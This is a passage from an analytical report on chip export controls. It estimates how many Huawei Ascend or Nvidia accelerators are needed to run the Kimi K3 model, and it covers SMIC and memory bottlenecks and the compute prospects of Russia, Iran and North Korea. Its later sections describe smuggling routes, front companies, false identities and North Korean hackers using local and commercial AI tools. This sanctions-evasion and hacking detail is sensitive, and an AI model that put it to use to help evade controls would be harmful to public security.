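Huawei sells two versions of its newest chip, the Ascend 950. Xu (2025), one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, said in the keynote speech *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* that they share a processor but have different memory. The 950PR has cheaper, slower memory and is mainly for reading prompts. The 950DT has faster memory, for writing responses and training models. Huawei also still makes the older 910C.

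The table compares the Ascend chips with Nvidia's H200 and B300. The 950PR's memory figures come from the market research firm TrendForce, which described the chip as launched. The 910C's figures come from Tom's Hardware.

| Chip | Memory | Bandwidth | Trillion operations a second, at 8 bits | Chips to hold K3's weights | Likely chips for one copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | 128 GB | 3.2 TB/s | 800 (at 16 bits) | 13 | 32 |
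| Ascend 950PR | 112 GB | 1.4 TB/s | 1,000 | 14 | 24 |
| Ascend 950DT | 144 GB | 4 TB/s | 1,000 | 11 | 16 |
| Nvidia H200 | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s | 1,980 | 12 | 16 |
| Nvidia B300 | 288 GB | 8 TB/s | about 5,000 | 6 | 8 |

The fifth column shows K3's 1,561 GB of weights divided by each chip's memory. The last column also allows for the cache and overhead and rounds up to whole eight-chip servers, except for the 910C figure, which comes from published instructions. Epoch AI expects the 950DTs that ship in 2026 to have only 96 GB, which would raise the 950DT's figure in the last column from 16 to 24.

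Sixteen 950DTs with 144 GB each would match eight B300s in total memory and bandwidth, so they could in principle generate text for a single user just as fast. At Epoch AI's assumed prices of about $20,000 for a 950DT and $40,000 for a B300, either set would cost about $320,000. The Ascends are much weaker at reading text, which depends on arithmetic speed. If they ran at 40 per cent of their 8-bit peak, the ministry with 10 million documents a day would need about 120 of them, compared with 24 B300s.

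By the US measure of total processing performance, the 950 scores 8,000, lower than both the 910C it replaces (about 12,800) and the H100 (15,800). Huawei made the processor smaller to get more working chips from each wafer. However, the 950 can calculate directly with 4-bit and 8-bit numbers, which suits models like K3.

### Loading K3 on Huawei servers

vLLM's guide for Huawei hardware runs K3 on four Atlas 800 A3 servers, each with eight 910Cs. A 910C consists of two processors with 64 GB each, and the software treats them as separate accelerators, so the guide counts 64.

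The experts are spread across all 64 processors and take up about 23 GB on each. Every server also stores its own copy of the remaining weights, which adds about 7 GB per processor. That leaves roughly half the memory for conversations and overhead. With only two servers, the weights would take up about 52 GB per processor, and the guide's limit for the model is 54 GB.

The guide's settings allow up to 64 conversations at once, each with up to 133,120 tokens of text. Longer conversations would need more memory. Kimi K2.6 is much easier to run. According to vLLM, a 4-bit version fits on a single A3 server.

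Huawei's next chip would also let K3 run on one server. ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026) reports that the Ascend 960DT will have 288 GB of memory, as much as a B300, and bandwidth of 9.6 terabytes a second. Huawei plans to release it in the first quarter of 2027. But each one will need as much memory as three of the 96 GB chips, so a memory shortage would limit how many Huawei can make.

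### How Huawei links many weaker chips

Huawei compensates for weak chips by connecting more of them. Nvidia's standard large system connects 72 accelerators in one rack with copper cables, while Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 connects 384 Ascend 910C chips across 16 racks. Copper cannot carry that much data over such distances, so optical links between the racks send it as light. Every chip can exchange data with every other at full speed.

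A mixture-of-experts model suits this design because spreading its experts over hundreds of chips means sending many small messages, and low latency matters more for these than very high bandwidth.

The next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, is much larger. Xu announced that it would have up to 8,192 950DT chips in 160 cabinets, covering 1,000 square metres. Epoch AI points out that Huawei cannot give so many chips full-speed links to one another. It arranges them in racks of 64, groups of 1,024 and finally the full system. Messages between distant chips may have to queue, so software must keep most of the traffic local. Huawei has not published measurements of how well this works.

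The approach uses a lot of electricity. SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that a CloudMatrix 384 draws 559 kilowatts, compared with 145 kilowatts for Nvidia's 72-chip rack of the time. The Huawei system was faster overall but used about 2.3 times as much power for the same amount of computing. Optical links account for part of this. TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) reports that new optical parts will save 550 kilowatts in a system of 4,096 chips, or about 134 watts per chip.

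The extra power needed to run one copy of K3 is affordable. At the CloudMatrix rate, 32 910Cs would draw about 47 kilowatts, compared with perhaps 16 for eight B300s. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, power for the 910Cs would cost about $41,000 a year. A small buyer doesn't need a giant system, since Techzine reports that Huawei's smaller Atlas 850E starts at eight chips. Power matters more for a national AI programme, particularly in Russia, where Putin named an electricity shortage as an obstacle to AI in November 2026, according to Reuters.

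### Which models run on Ascend, and how well

Leading Chinese models now support Ascend from the day they are released. TrendForce reports that Huawei's A2, A3 and 950 systems could run both versions of DeepSeek V4 as soon as it came out in April 2026. SemiAnalysis confirms that Huawei documented and demonstrated this, and adds that Nvidia's own inference program did not work well with V4 until SemiAnalysis fixed part of it. Daily News' *Huawei Announces Day-Zero Ascend Support for Moonshot AI's 2.8T Kimi K3 Model* describes a similar announcement for K3, covering inference and training.

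DeepSeek's business plans suggest that Ascend works in commercial use, because the company tied its capacity forecast and its pricing to the supply of the chips. The South China Morning Post reported that DeepSeek expected V4's capacity to remain limited until Ascend 950 systems arrived in the second half of the year. Fortune (2026) reported that DeepSeek planned to cut its price for V4-Pro as Huawei made more of the chips.

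Release-day support means that a model runs, but not that it runs fast. vLLM's K3 guide explains how to measure speed without giving any results, and its example uses a nightly development build of the software. Huawei's tests of an older model are a rough substitute. In *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384*, a 2025 paper, Huawei and the cloud company SiliconFlow reported that one 910C could read up to 6,688 tokens a second with DeepSeek-R1 and write 1,943. R1 has 37 billion active parameters and K3 has 104 billion. At the same efficiency:

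6,688 × 37 ÷ 104 ≈ 2,400 tokens per second

The ministry has to read about 231,000 tokens a second, so it would need about 97 Ascend 910C chips, or 13 servers. That is roughly twice the number of Nvidia chips implied by SGLang's best measurement for K3. This estimate is optimistic, because Huawei had spent months tuning its software for DeepSeek's design.

Ascend's main weakness is its software platform, CANN, Huawei's equivalent of Nvidia's CUDA. Epoch AI considers CANN years behind. Such software turns a model's calculations into instructions for the chip, and it can matter as much as the hardware. On identical Nvidia racks, one inference program produced 9,228 tokens a second per chip and another produced 1,920. Demanding customers have been telling Nvidia what runs slowly for many years. Huawei now gets more of these reports because Chinese developers who can't get Nvidia chips have to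 make Ascend work. Huawei has also published much of CANN's code, and developers can program the Ascend 950 in a style closer to Nvidia's.

### Fine-tuning and training

Ascend has a worse record in training than in inference. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend, failed to complete a run even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia chips. The South China Morning Post wrote in 2026 that the best Chinese models still depended on US chips for training.

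Fine-tuning is a much smaller job. Full fine-tuning of a model the size of T-Pro 2.0 needs 512 GB of memory, and one A3 server has 1,024 GB. If the software were as efficient as Nvidia's, 32 910Cs could repeat T-Bank's 37 hours of disclosed training in about 46 hours. Low-rank adaptation of K3 needs about 1.8 TB, which fits easily in the memory of the four servers that run the model. Full fine-tuning of K3 needs 44.8 TB, and a CloudMatrix 384 has 49 TB, which leaves little room for working memory.

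Software faults also do less damage in a short training run, since an engineer can restart a two-day job after a crash. A Russian bank could probably adapt a model on Ascend, though its staff would have to move their training programs from CUDA to Chinese tools that fewer people have experience with.

### How many Ascends Huawei makes

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascends in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026. Huawei itself expects to ship 1.5 million that year, according to the Wall Street Journal. Nvidia will make about 5.9 million accelerators in 2026, and most are far more powerful than Ascends.

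| Chip | Estimated output in 2026 | Source of memory | Copies of K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | Chinese memory slower than HBM | 31,000 |
| 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled and smuggled Korean HBM | 13,000 |
| 950DT (96 GB) | 320,000 | Mostly Chinese HBM, some smuggled | 13,000 |

The total provides about as much computing power as 880,000 H100s, less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's output. The same chips could still hold some 57,000 copies of K3.

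The product mix is uncertain, and the smuggling estimate is especially uncertain because Epoch AI inferred it from unusual jumps in two memory distributors' revenue. Deliveries are growing, however, according to Huawei's own figures. The company had installed more than 300 of its 910C supernodes, which hold up to 384 chips each, by September 2025, and TechNode reports that the total exceeded 1,000 a year later.

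### The manufacturing bottleneck at SMIC

SMIC cannot print the smallest circuits because it lacks extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes them, and the Dutch government, under American pressure, has not let it sell them to China. SMIC uses older machines and exposes the same layer of a chip several times to draw finer lines. Each extra exposure takes time and adds a chance of error. SMIC's best mass-production process fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half the density of the process that Taiwan's TSMC will use for Nvidia's next generation of chips.

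Errors are especially costly for large chips. A standard approximation gives the share of chips without a fatal defect:

working share ≈ e^(−defects per mm² × area in mm²)

Epoch AI's example is a phone processor of 137 square millimetres, 70 per cent of which work. The same defect rate can be applied to the 910C, which has two processors of about 665 square millimetres each, and the 950, whose two measure about 400:

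665 mm²: about 18 per cent work

400 mm²: about 35 per cent work

A wafer also fits more of the smaller processors, so it would yield about 3.3 times as many good ones. SMIC's real defect rate may differ, but the calculation shows why Huawei accepted a smaller processor.

Huawei avoided this problem for a while by using foreign factories. Epoch AI says Huawei obtained about $500 million of TSMC wafers through another Chinese company, Sophgo, which has denied any business with Huawei. Those wafers went into many of the 910Cs, but the 950 depends far more on SMIC.

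The controls have slowed SMIC but not stopped it. In October 2022 the United States made American toolmakers withdraw their engineers from advanced Chinese factories. Yet the share of working chips on the Ascend production line had risen from 20 to 40 per cent within a year, according to an early 2025 Financial Times report cited by Rhodium Group. SMIC can keep improving as long as its existing machines run.

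### The memory bottleneck

High-bandwidth memory is scarcer than processors in 2026. Until recently Huawei bought nearly all of its supply from South Korea. In December 2024 the US restricted exports of every generation then in production, but Chinese companies had bought about 13 million 16 GB stacks in the last months of that year. A 910C takes eight stacks, so this was enough for about 1.6 million chips. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026.

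CXMT, China's largest memory maker, is quickly expanding its HBM production from a small base. SemiAnalysis' estimates, which Epoch AI uses, put that production at 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. Other Chinese chip designers will want part of that output. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese HBM alone, its computing output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028.

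Smuggling high-bandwidth memory (HBM) would help Huawei only to a limited extent. In Epoch AI's most extreme scenario, Huawei smuggles in ten times as much HBM in 2028 as Chinese factories supply to it, at a cost of more than $40 billion. Its output would still be only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's.

Huawei has already found one way around the shortage. It describes the 950PR's memory as its own low-cost HBM, but Epoch AI thinks it is closer to the ordinary memory in phones, judging by its low bandwidth and a photograph of the chip. China can make that kind in large quantities. Twenty-four 950PRs have a combined bandwidth of about 34 terabytes a second, which limits K3 to about 245 tokens a second for one user. The real speed would be much lower but probably still comfortable for an analyst. The memory controls therefore reduce how many people China can serve, but they don't prevent anyone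 with a few dozen of these chips from running K3.

### Sberbank's interest and the Chinese queue

During Putin's visit to Beijing in May 2026, Sber's chief executive, German Gref, told Russian state television, "We are hoping that we will be able to use Chinese microchips for GigaChat." Bryanski, who reported the remark for Reuters, noted that Gref did not say which chips. The Ascend 950 is the most likely candidate, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russia's Sberbank wants Chinese chips for its GigaChat AI*. According to a later article on Euronext, Gref discussed a purchase during the visit.

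Sber would have to compete with ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba, which were rushing to order the same chips. They buy in much larger volumes, and Beijing wants them to use Chinese hardware. Rhodium Group explained in early 2025 that US officials were counting on SMIC having so many domestic orders that few Chinese chips would be left for foreign data centres.

Reuters reported in late November that Russian supercomputers were still running on outdated graphics processors. This suggests that no very large Ascend delivery had arrived by then, but a few servers could easily have gone unreported.

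The shortage limits Russia only if China chooses not to share its chips. One per cent of Huawei's 2026 output would be 15,000 chips, roughly equal in computing power to 8,800 H100s. That would at least match Sber's reported stock of 9,000 GPUs. The chips would cost perhaps $300 million, and losing them would barely affect ByteDance. Beijing could arrange such a sale if it valued its relationship with Russia enough, but it would then control Russia's supply of replacements and spare parts, much as Washington hoped to do with Nvidia's chips.

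### Exports of chips and of computing time

Huawei wants foreign customers, and in March it presented the Atlas 950 SuperPoD in Barcelona as a new option for the world (Huawei, 2026), but selling the machines abroad has been harder. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national project with 3,000 Ascends. Her office withdrew the remarks within a day or so, and Huawei said it had not sold Ascend chips in Malaysia.

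Remote access lets Huawei serve foreign customers while the chips stay in China. ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, reports that a cluster of Ascend 950DT chips for foreign customers opened on China's southern coast in November. Huawei built it with several other Chinese companies for a billion yuan, about $150 million. If chips cost $20,000 each, the whole sum would have bought only 7,500. Huawei also planned to open its Ascend 950 cloud service to customers worldwide on 30 November, according to TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026).

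A Russian ministry could run K3 on such a service without importing anything, and the US wrote its threshold of 12 million TPP to restrict American chips. But the ministry would depend on China for access and expose its documents there, so it would still want its own servers for secret work.

### The US warning on Ascend

On 13 May 2025 BIS warned that using Ascend chips could violate US export law, even though a Chinese company designs them. It reasoned that the foreign direct product rule very probably covers advanced Chinese chips, and that making or transferring the chips probably broke the law because Huawei and its manufacturers did not have the licences they needed. General Prohibition 10 forbids anyone to buy, use, finance or service an item they know was involved in a violation.

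BIS named the 910B, 910C and 910D. The 950 did not yet exist, but the same argument would apply to it because its TPP of 8,000 exceeds the 4,800 limit. BIS first announced that using Ascends "anywhere in the world" broke US rules. It soon replaced this with a milder warning about the risk, but left the legal guidance in place. China's commerce ministry called the policy bullying and threatened legal action against anyone who helped enforce it.

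The warning can deter a company that has something to lose in the United States. A Malaysian data centre that buys Ascends risks fines and, worse, losing its future supply of Nvidia chips. Sber has been under full US blocking sanctions since April 2022 and can't legally buy Nvidia chips anyway. Iran and North Korea are in the same position. Huawei itself has been on the Entity List since 2019.

The threat may still affect intermediaries. A Chinese bank that handles Sber's payment could lose access to the dollar system under the separate sanctions on Russia, and a shipping company or reseller might refuse the order for the same reason. This can delay a sale and raise its price, but it is unlikely to prevent one that the Chinese government has decided to support.

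## Iran and North Korea: two states with little computing power

Chip controls should have their strongest effect in Iran and North Korea. Neither country makes advanced chips, and the embargoes on both cover ordinary servers and gaming cards as well as accelerators. Yet both have announced their own AI systems. Outsiders can't easily judge these systems, because most of the evidence on Iran comes from Iranian officials and much of that on North Korea comes from one South Korean institute.

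### Iran's national AI platform

Iran presented a prototype of a national AI platform in March 2025. According to *Iran unveils national AI platform prototype* (2025) by Iran International, a broadcaster based outside the country, the government developed the platform with Sharif University of Technology and wanted it to keep working when the internet is disrupted. MEA Tech Watch's *Iran Unveils Prototype of National AI Platform to Counter Technological Challenges* adds that work began in October 2023 and that the platform includes language models running on GPUs.

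Iranian officials describe the origin of the national AI platform's technology in two ways. CISTC, a government centre for scientific cooperation, calls the platform entirely indigenous in *Iran unveils national open-source AI platform to align with global advancements*. But in CISTC's *Iran to launch open-source AI platform with government support*, the vice president for science, Hossein Afshin, describes a strategy of using and localizing successful foreign models. Both descriptions could be accurate if "indigenous" means that Iranian engineers run foreign open-weight models on machines in Iran, though it is not clear which models those would be. Afshin's stated aim in CISTC's *Iran launches national AI platform, smart pathway* was to avoid "relying on foreign APIs", which self-hosting any open-weight model would achieve.

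The official statements on hardware don't fit together well. In *Iran embarks on AI development with national open-source platform*, CISTC credits the platform to a "robust" GPU farm, as if the farm already existed, and promises a test version in September 2025 and a final release in March 2026. Yet in August 2025 Afshin was still trying to switch on all the GPUs by early October, according to *VP* (2025), a report by the Iranian news agency ANA. Iran Daily's *Iran to launch national GPU farm for AI training by late September* quotes him warning of a slight delay "due to the country's circumstances". He may have meant the war that June, when Israel and the United States bombed Iran, or the power cuts that summer.

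There is no reliable public figure for the number of GPUs, and a "GPU farm" could have eight chips or eight thousand. When Iran first announced its plans, Data Center Dynamics' *Iran plans GPU data center to host national AI system* noted that it was unclear which GPUs the country could use, given the sanctions. Iran may well be able to run a small or medium-sized open-weight model, but it is impossible to tell from the official claims whether it can load Kimi K3.

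Self-hosting has an extra advantage for Iran, whose government has repeatedly cut the country off from the global internet, including during the June 2025 war. A shutdown blocks access to foreign chatbots, but a model on a server in Tehran can keep answering over the domestic network. Power cuts are a bigger threat because they stop the server unless it has a generator.

Iran can also buy the results of AI from companies that have chips. In *Chinese satellite firm used 16 Nvidia A800 GPUs to train military-spotting AI*, Shilov (2026) reports that a Chinese company trained software to recognize military targets and later sold Iran a satellite, which Iran used to target US bases in Saudi Arabia and Jordan. Sixteen 80 GB A800s have 1,280 GB of memory, too little for K3 but plenty for image recognition. The embargo on Iran could not prevent the training because the company did it in China, where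 Nvidia could legally sell the A800 until October 2023.

### Older gaming cards in North Korean research

Most of what outsiders know about North Korean AI comes from scientific papers. In *North Korea's Artificial Intelligence Research*, Kim (2024) traces the field to a 1998 program called Eunbyul and warns that the country's secrecy makes its AI abilities unusually hard to assess. 38 North's *North Korea's International Network for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024) uses publications to study how North Korean researchers work with foreign ones.

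North Korean researchers' papers suggest they have adapted to weak hardware. The Institute for National Security Strategy (INSS), a South Korean government think tank, found that they favour lightweight methods for recognizing faces, tracking objects and synthesizing speech, according to MLex's *North Korea's AI research heightens cyber risks, South Korean institute warns* (2025). These methods need little power and data. In June 2026 the INSS reported that North Korea relies on older Nvidia graphics cards and Qualcomm chips for military use, surveillance and hacking, according to Ground News' *North Korea uses older Nvidia, Qualcomm tech to boost AI capabilities*.

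Patrick, in *North Korea weaponizes banned Nvidia GPUs in push to steal more crypto*, identifies one of the cards as a GeForce RTX 2700. Nvidia never sold a card with that name, so Patrick probably meant the RTX 2070, a gaming card from 2018 with 8 GB of memory. Storing K3's weights would take 196 of them. But a single card could hold a model the size of T-lite at 4 bits per parameter and generate up to about 100 tokens a second, enough for thousands of phishing emails a day.

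Published research may underestimate North Korea's hardware, because hacking units and weapons laboratories have little reason to publish. Daily NK's *North Korea smuggles high-end computers and GPUs from China for hacking* (2026) reported in January that state agencies were ordering top-end GPUs costing tens of thousands of dollars each. The buyers were mostly powerful agencies in charge of hacking or military research, and the goods crossed the Chinese border illegally. At that price the GPUs would be data-centre accelerators. The report relies on one anonymous source in China and gives no quantities, so it is weak evidence that North Korea has enough GPUs for a very large model.

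### The Fountain of Wisdom chatbot

In November 2026, North Korean television showed a chatbot called Fountain of Wisdom. Researchers at Kim Il Sung University and a Pyongyang software company developed it, according to The News International's *North Korea unveils ‘Fountain of Wisdom’ AI chatbot with strict limits* (2026). It accepts only questions about science and technology and checks each one for forbidden subjects before answering.

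Nobody outside North Korea has established which model its chatbot uses. Kim Min-jung of INSS told Radio Free Asia (*North Korea unveils AI chatbot, but puts ideological control before innovation*, 2026) that open-weight models carry the results of computing on tens of thousands of chips across borders in a single file, and that adapting one takes only a few older chips. The second claim is true of small models, since low-rank adaptation can fit them on a single gaming card, but not of the largest, such as K3, which needs a whole B300 server even with that method.

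A paper from June 2026 shows that North Korean researchers can also train a very small language model. Researchers at the State Academy of Sciences built a reduced version of GPT-2, an OpenAI design from 2019, trained it on Korean text and used it to help a computer read handwriting. The smallest version OpenAI published has 124 million parameters. Training it takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, or about 2 GB in total, plus working space, so an 8 GB gaming card would be enough. Radio Free Asia notes that the paper doesn't show that the researchers downloaded OpenAI's weights.

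The television report also says little about how much the chatbot is used, and North Korea has not said how many people can use it. One computer with a gaming graphics card could run a demonstration at an exhibition, but serving every university in the country would take many more machines.

### Local models on hackers' servers

The most detailed evidence of self-hosting concerns Kimsuky, a hacking group under North Korea's military intelligence agency. Genians, a South Korean security company, spent months examining logs from servers that the group used to control its malware. The Block's *North Korea's Kimsuky integrates AI into cyberattacks targeting crypto and finance* (2026) reported the findings on 10 August.

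The logs contained traces of Ollama, GPT4All and Msty, three free programs for running open-weight models. The operators had set up GPT4All to answer questions from a collection of their own documents. They had also gathered software for speeding up models on Nvidia GPUs, along with Whisper, OpenAI's downloadable speech recognition model. Genians suggests that such tools could help the group search stolen files and transcribe stolen recordings.

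These jobs need much less hardware than having a model read every document. A document search tool uses a small model to index the collection, then picks a few relevant passages for each question and gives only those to the language model. If it picks ten passages of 500 tokens each, the model reads 5,000 tokens, compared with 20 billion for all of the ministry's 10 million documents. An intelligence unit could therefore get useful answers from a very large collection with a modest model on one machine.

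Genians found no training data or fine-tuned models. The operators had saved Korean tutorials on basic tasks, such as running a language model from a C# program, and Genians concluded that the operators were still learning to build existing AI into their tools. The logs show that North Korean hackers can install and run open-weight models, but contain no evidence that they can adapt them.

Genians does not say which models the group ran or how powerful its computers were. The machines may not have been in North Korea. One machine's manufacturer was listed as "Arirang", a North Korean brand, but Genians does not consider this enough to identify the computer or its setting.

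### Could they pay for the servers?

North Korea's best-documented source of foreign currency is theft. After a Russian veto ended the UN expert panel that monitored sanctions on the country, eleven governments set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team in October 2024, as Security Council Report's *February 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) explains. The team found that North Korea stole at least $1.65 billion of cryptocurrency between January and September 2025, including $1.4 billion from the exchange Bybit, according to The Star's *North Korea using crypto, IT workers to dodge UN sanctions* (2025). Global Sanctions' *US Department of State statement on DPRK sanctions monitoring report* (2026) reports a US figure of more than $2 billion for all of 2025.

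The figure for Iran is much weaker. Envisioning's *Iran sovereign AI infrastructure* puts the government's 2025 research and development funding at more than $215 million but does not make clear how much was for AI.

The table compares these sums with the cost of B300 servers at $3 million each, roughly the Chinese black-market price in October 2026.

| Purchase | Cost | Share of Iran's $215 million | Share of North Korea's $2 billion |
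|---|---|---|---|
| One copy of Kimi K3 (1 server) | $3 million | 1.4% | 0.15% |
| The ministry, with 200 tokens of output per document (8 servers) | $24 million | 11% | 1.2% |
| The ministry, with 1,000 tokens of output per document (14 servers) | $42 million | 20% | 2.1% |

North Korea can't spend everything it steals, because money launderers take a share and exchanges freeze some of the funds. But a tenth of the 2025 total would still buy the largest of these installations more than four times over. Its income may also have risen sharply since. The Record reported that hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the exchange Binance in late October 2026, and that the FBI blamed North Korea. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *North Korea Deploys Its Own AI Chatbot*, writes that the thieves probably used AI.

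Iran could easily afford the servers for one copy. The ministry's servers would take a large part of the research budget, though the armed forces could presumably pay for their own. Either state could also buy four older H100 servers, enough to hold K3, for about $1.1 million at the price Russian buyers paid in 2024.

### Supply, electricity and staff

Since money is not the main obstacle, either state is more likely to run short of suppliers, electricity or skilled staff.

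Electricity matters little at this scale, even in countries with frequent power cuts. At 2 kilowatts per chip, including the server and cooling, one B300 server draws about 16 kilowatts and fourteen draw about 224, which a diesel generator can supply. Training on ten thousand chips would need about 20 megawatts, which is much harder to provide reliably or to hide from satellites.

Iran probably has enough skilled people to run or fine-tune an open-weight model. T-Bank's work on T-Pro 2.0 suggests that this takes only a small team. Afshin says that Iran ranks among the top 12 to 14 countries in creating AI knowledge, according to *Iran ranks among world's top 14 nations in AI knowledge creation* (2026), from the state broadcaster PressTV. This is a government claim, and a ranking of research does not measure the ability to run a cluster.

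The evidence on North Korean staff's skills is mixed. Kimsuky's tutorials suggest that its hackers are beginners, but they are only one group, and the country also has researchers who can train a small model from scratch. A defector quoted in NK Insider's *Overseas experts worry how North Korea might use AI* says the main difficulties are international exchange, internet access and high-performance hardware. Slow internet access need not prevent North Korea from getting K3's weights. The 1.56-terabyte download would take about 35 hours at 100 megabits a second, and a traveller could carry the weights in on a single 2-terabyte drive.

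Access to suppliers is therefore the most likely limit for both states. Smugglers can move an eight-chip server in a van, though it weighs well over 100 kilograms. Iranian buyers have long used front companies in the United Arab Emirates to obtain American electronics. A single purchase would be enough to run one copy of K3, but larger jobs would require many. Each delivery gives investigators another chance to find the seller, and the buyer also needs a steady supply of spare parts.

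If North Korea can afford the servers and smuggle in a few, it is puzzling that outsiders keep finding old gaming cards. Sellers may refuse to deal with it, which would mean the controls are working. The government may see no need for a very large model because small ones and foreign services already do what its hackers want. Or it may have better servers that outsiders haven't seen. The published evidence doesn't show which explanation is right, so the lack of any known North Korean copy of K3 doesn't prove that chip controls prevented one. A seized shipment, or a log showing the model and the hardware, would be much stronger evidence.

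### Foreign services under false identities

North Korean hackers use commercial AI services as well as models they run themselves. In the logs Genians examined, operators wrote questions in Korean, translated them with Google Translate and pasted the English into ChatGPT, although OpenAI does not serve North Korea. They also used Cursor, an AI coding tool. Korea JoongAng Daily's *North using generative AI to train hackers, conduct research, experts say* describes similar use of ChatGPT in hacker training and at universities. In November 2026 Google reported that a suspected North Korean group had exploited AI coding assistants to spread malware at cryptocurrency organizations, according to *North Korean hackers using AI coding assistant to spread malware* (Reddy, 2026).

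North Korea also has long experience with false identities. In October 2026, the US Justice Department charged 14 people with helping North Koreans get remote jobs at American companies and seized 187 devices (Reddy, 2026, *US announces sweeping crackdown on North Koreans working for American IT firms*). People who can pass an employer's checks could presumably also rent accelerators through an intermediary. US embargoes prohibit such rentals, and the November 2026 rule adds further controls on large rentals, but both measures depend on the data centre finding out who its customer is.

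Either state could run K3 on rented accelerators without importing any hardware, but it would then depend on a data centre that could cut it off. Payment and connection records could also help investigators identify the customer. With hosted services such as ChatGPT, the provider can see the requests as well. Kimsuky's operators, for example, asked ChatGPT how to turn off a reporting feature in Microsoft's antivirus software. If they had run a model on their own server, OpenAI would not have seen the question.
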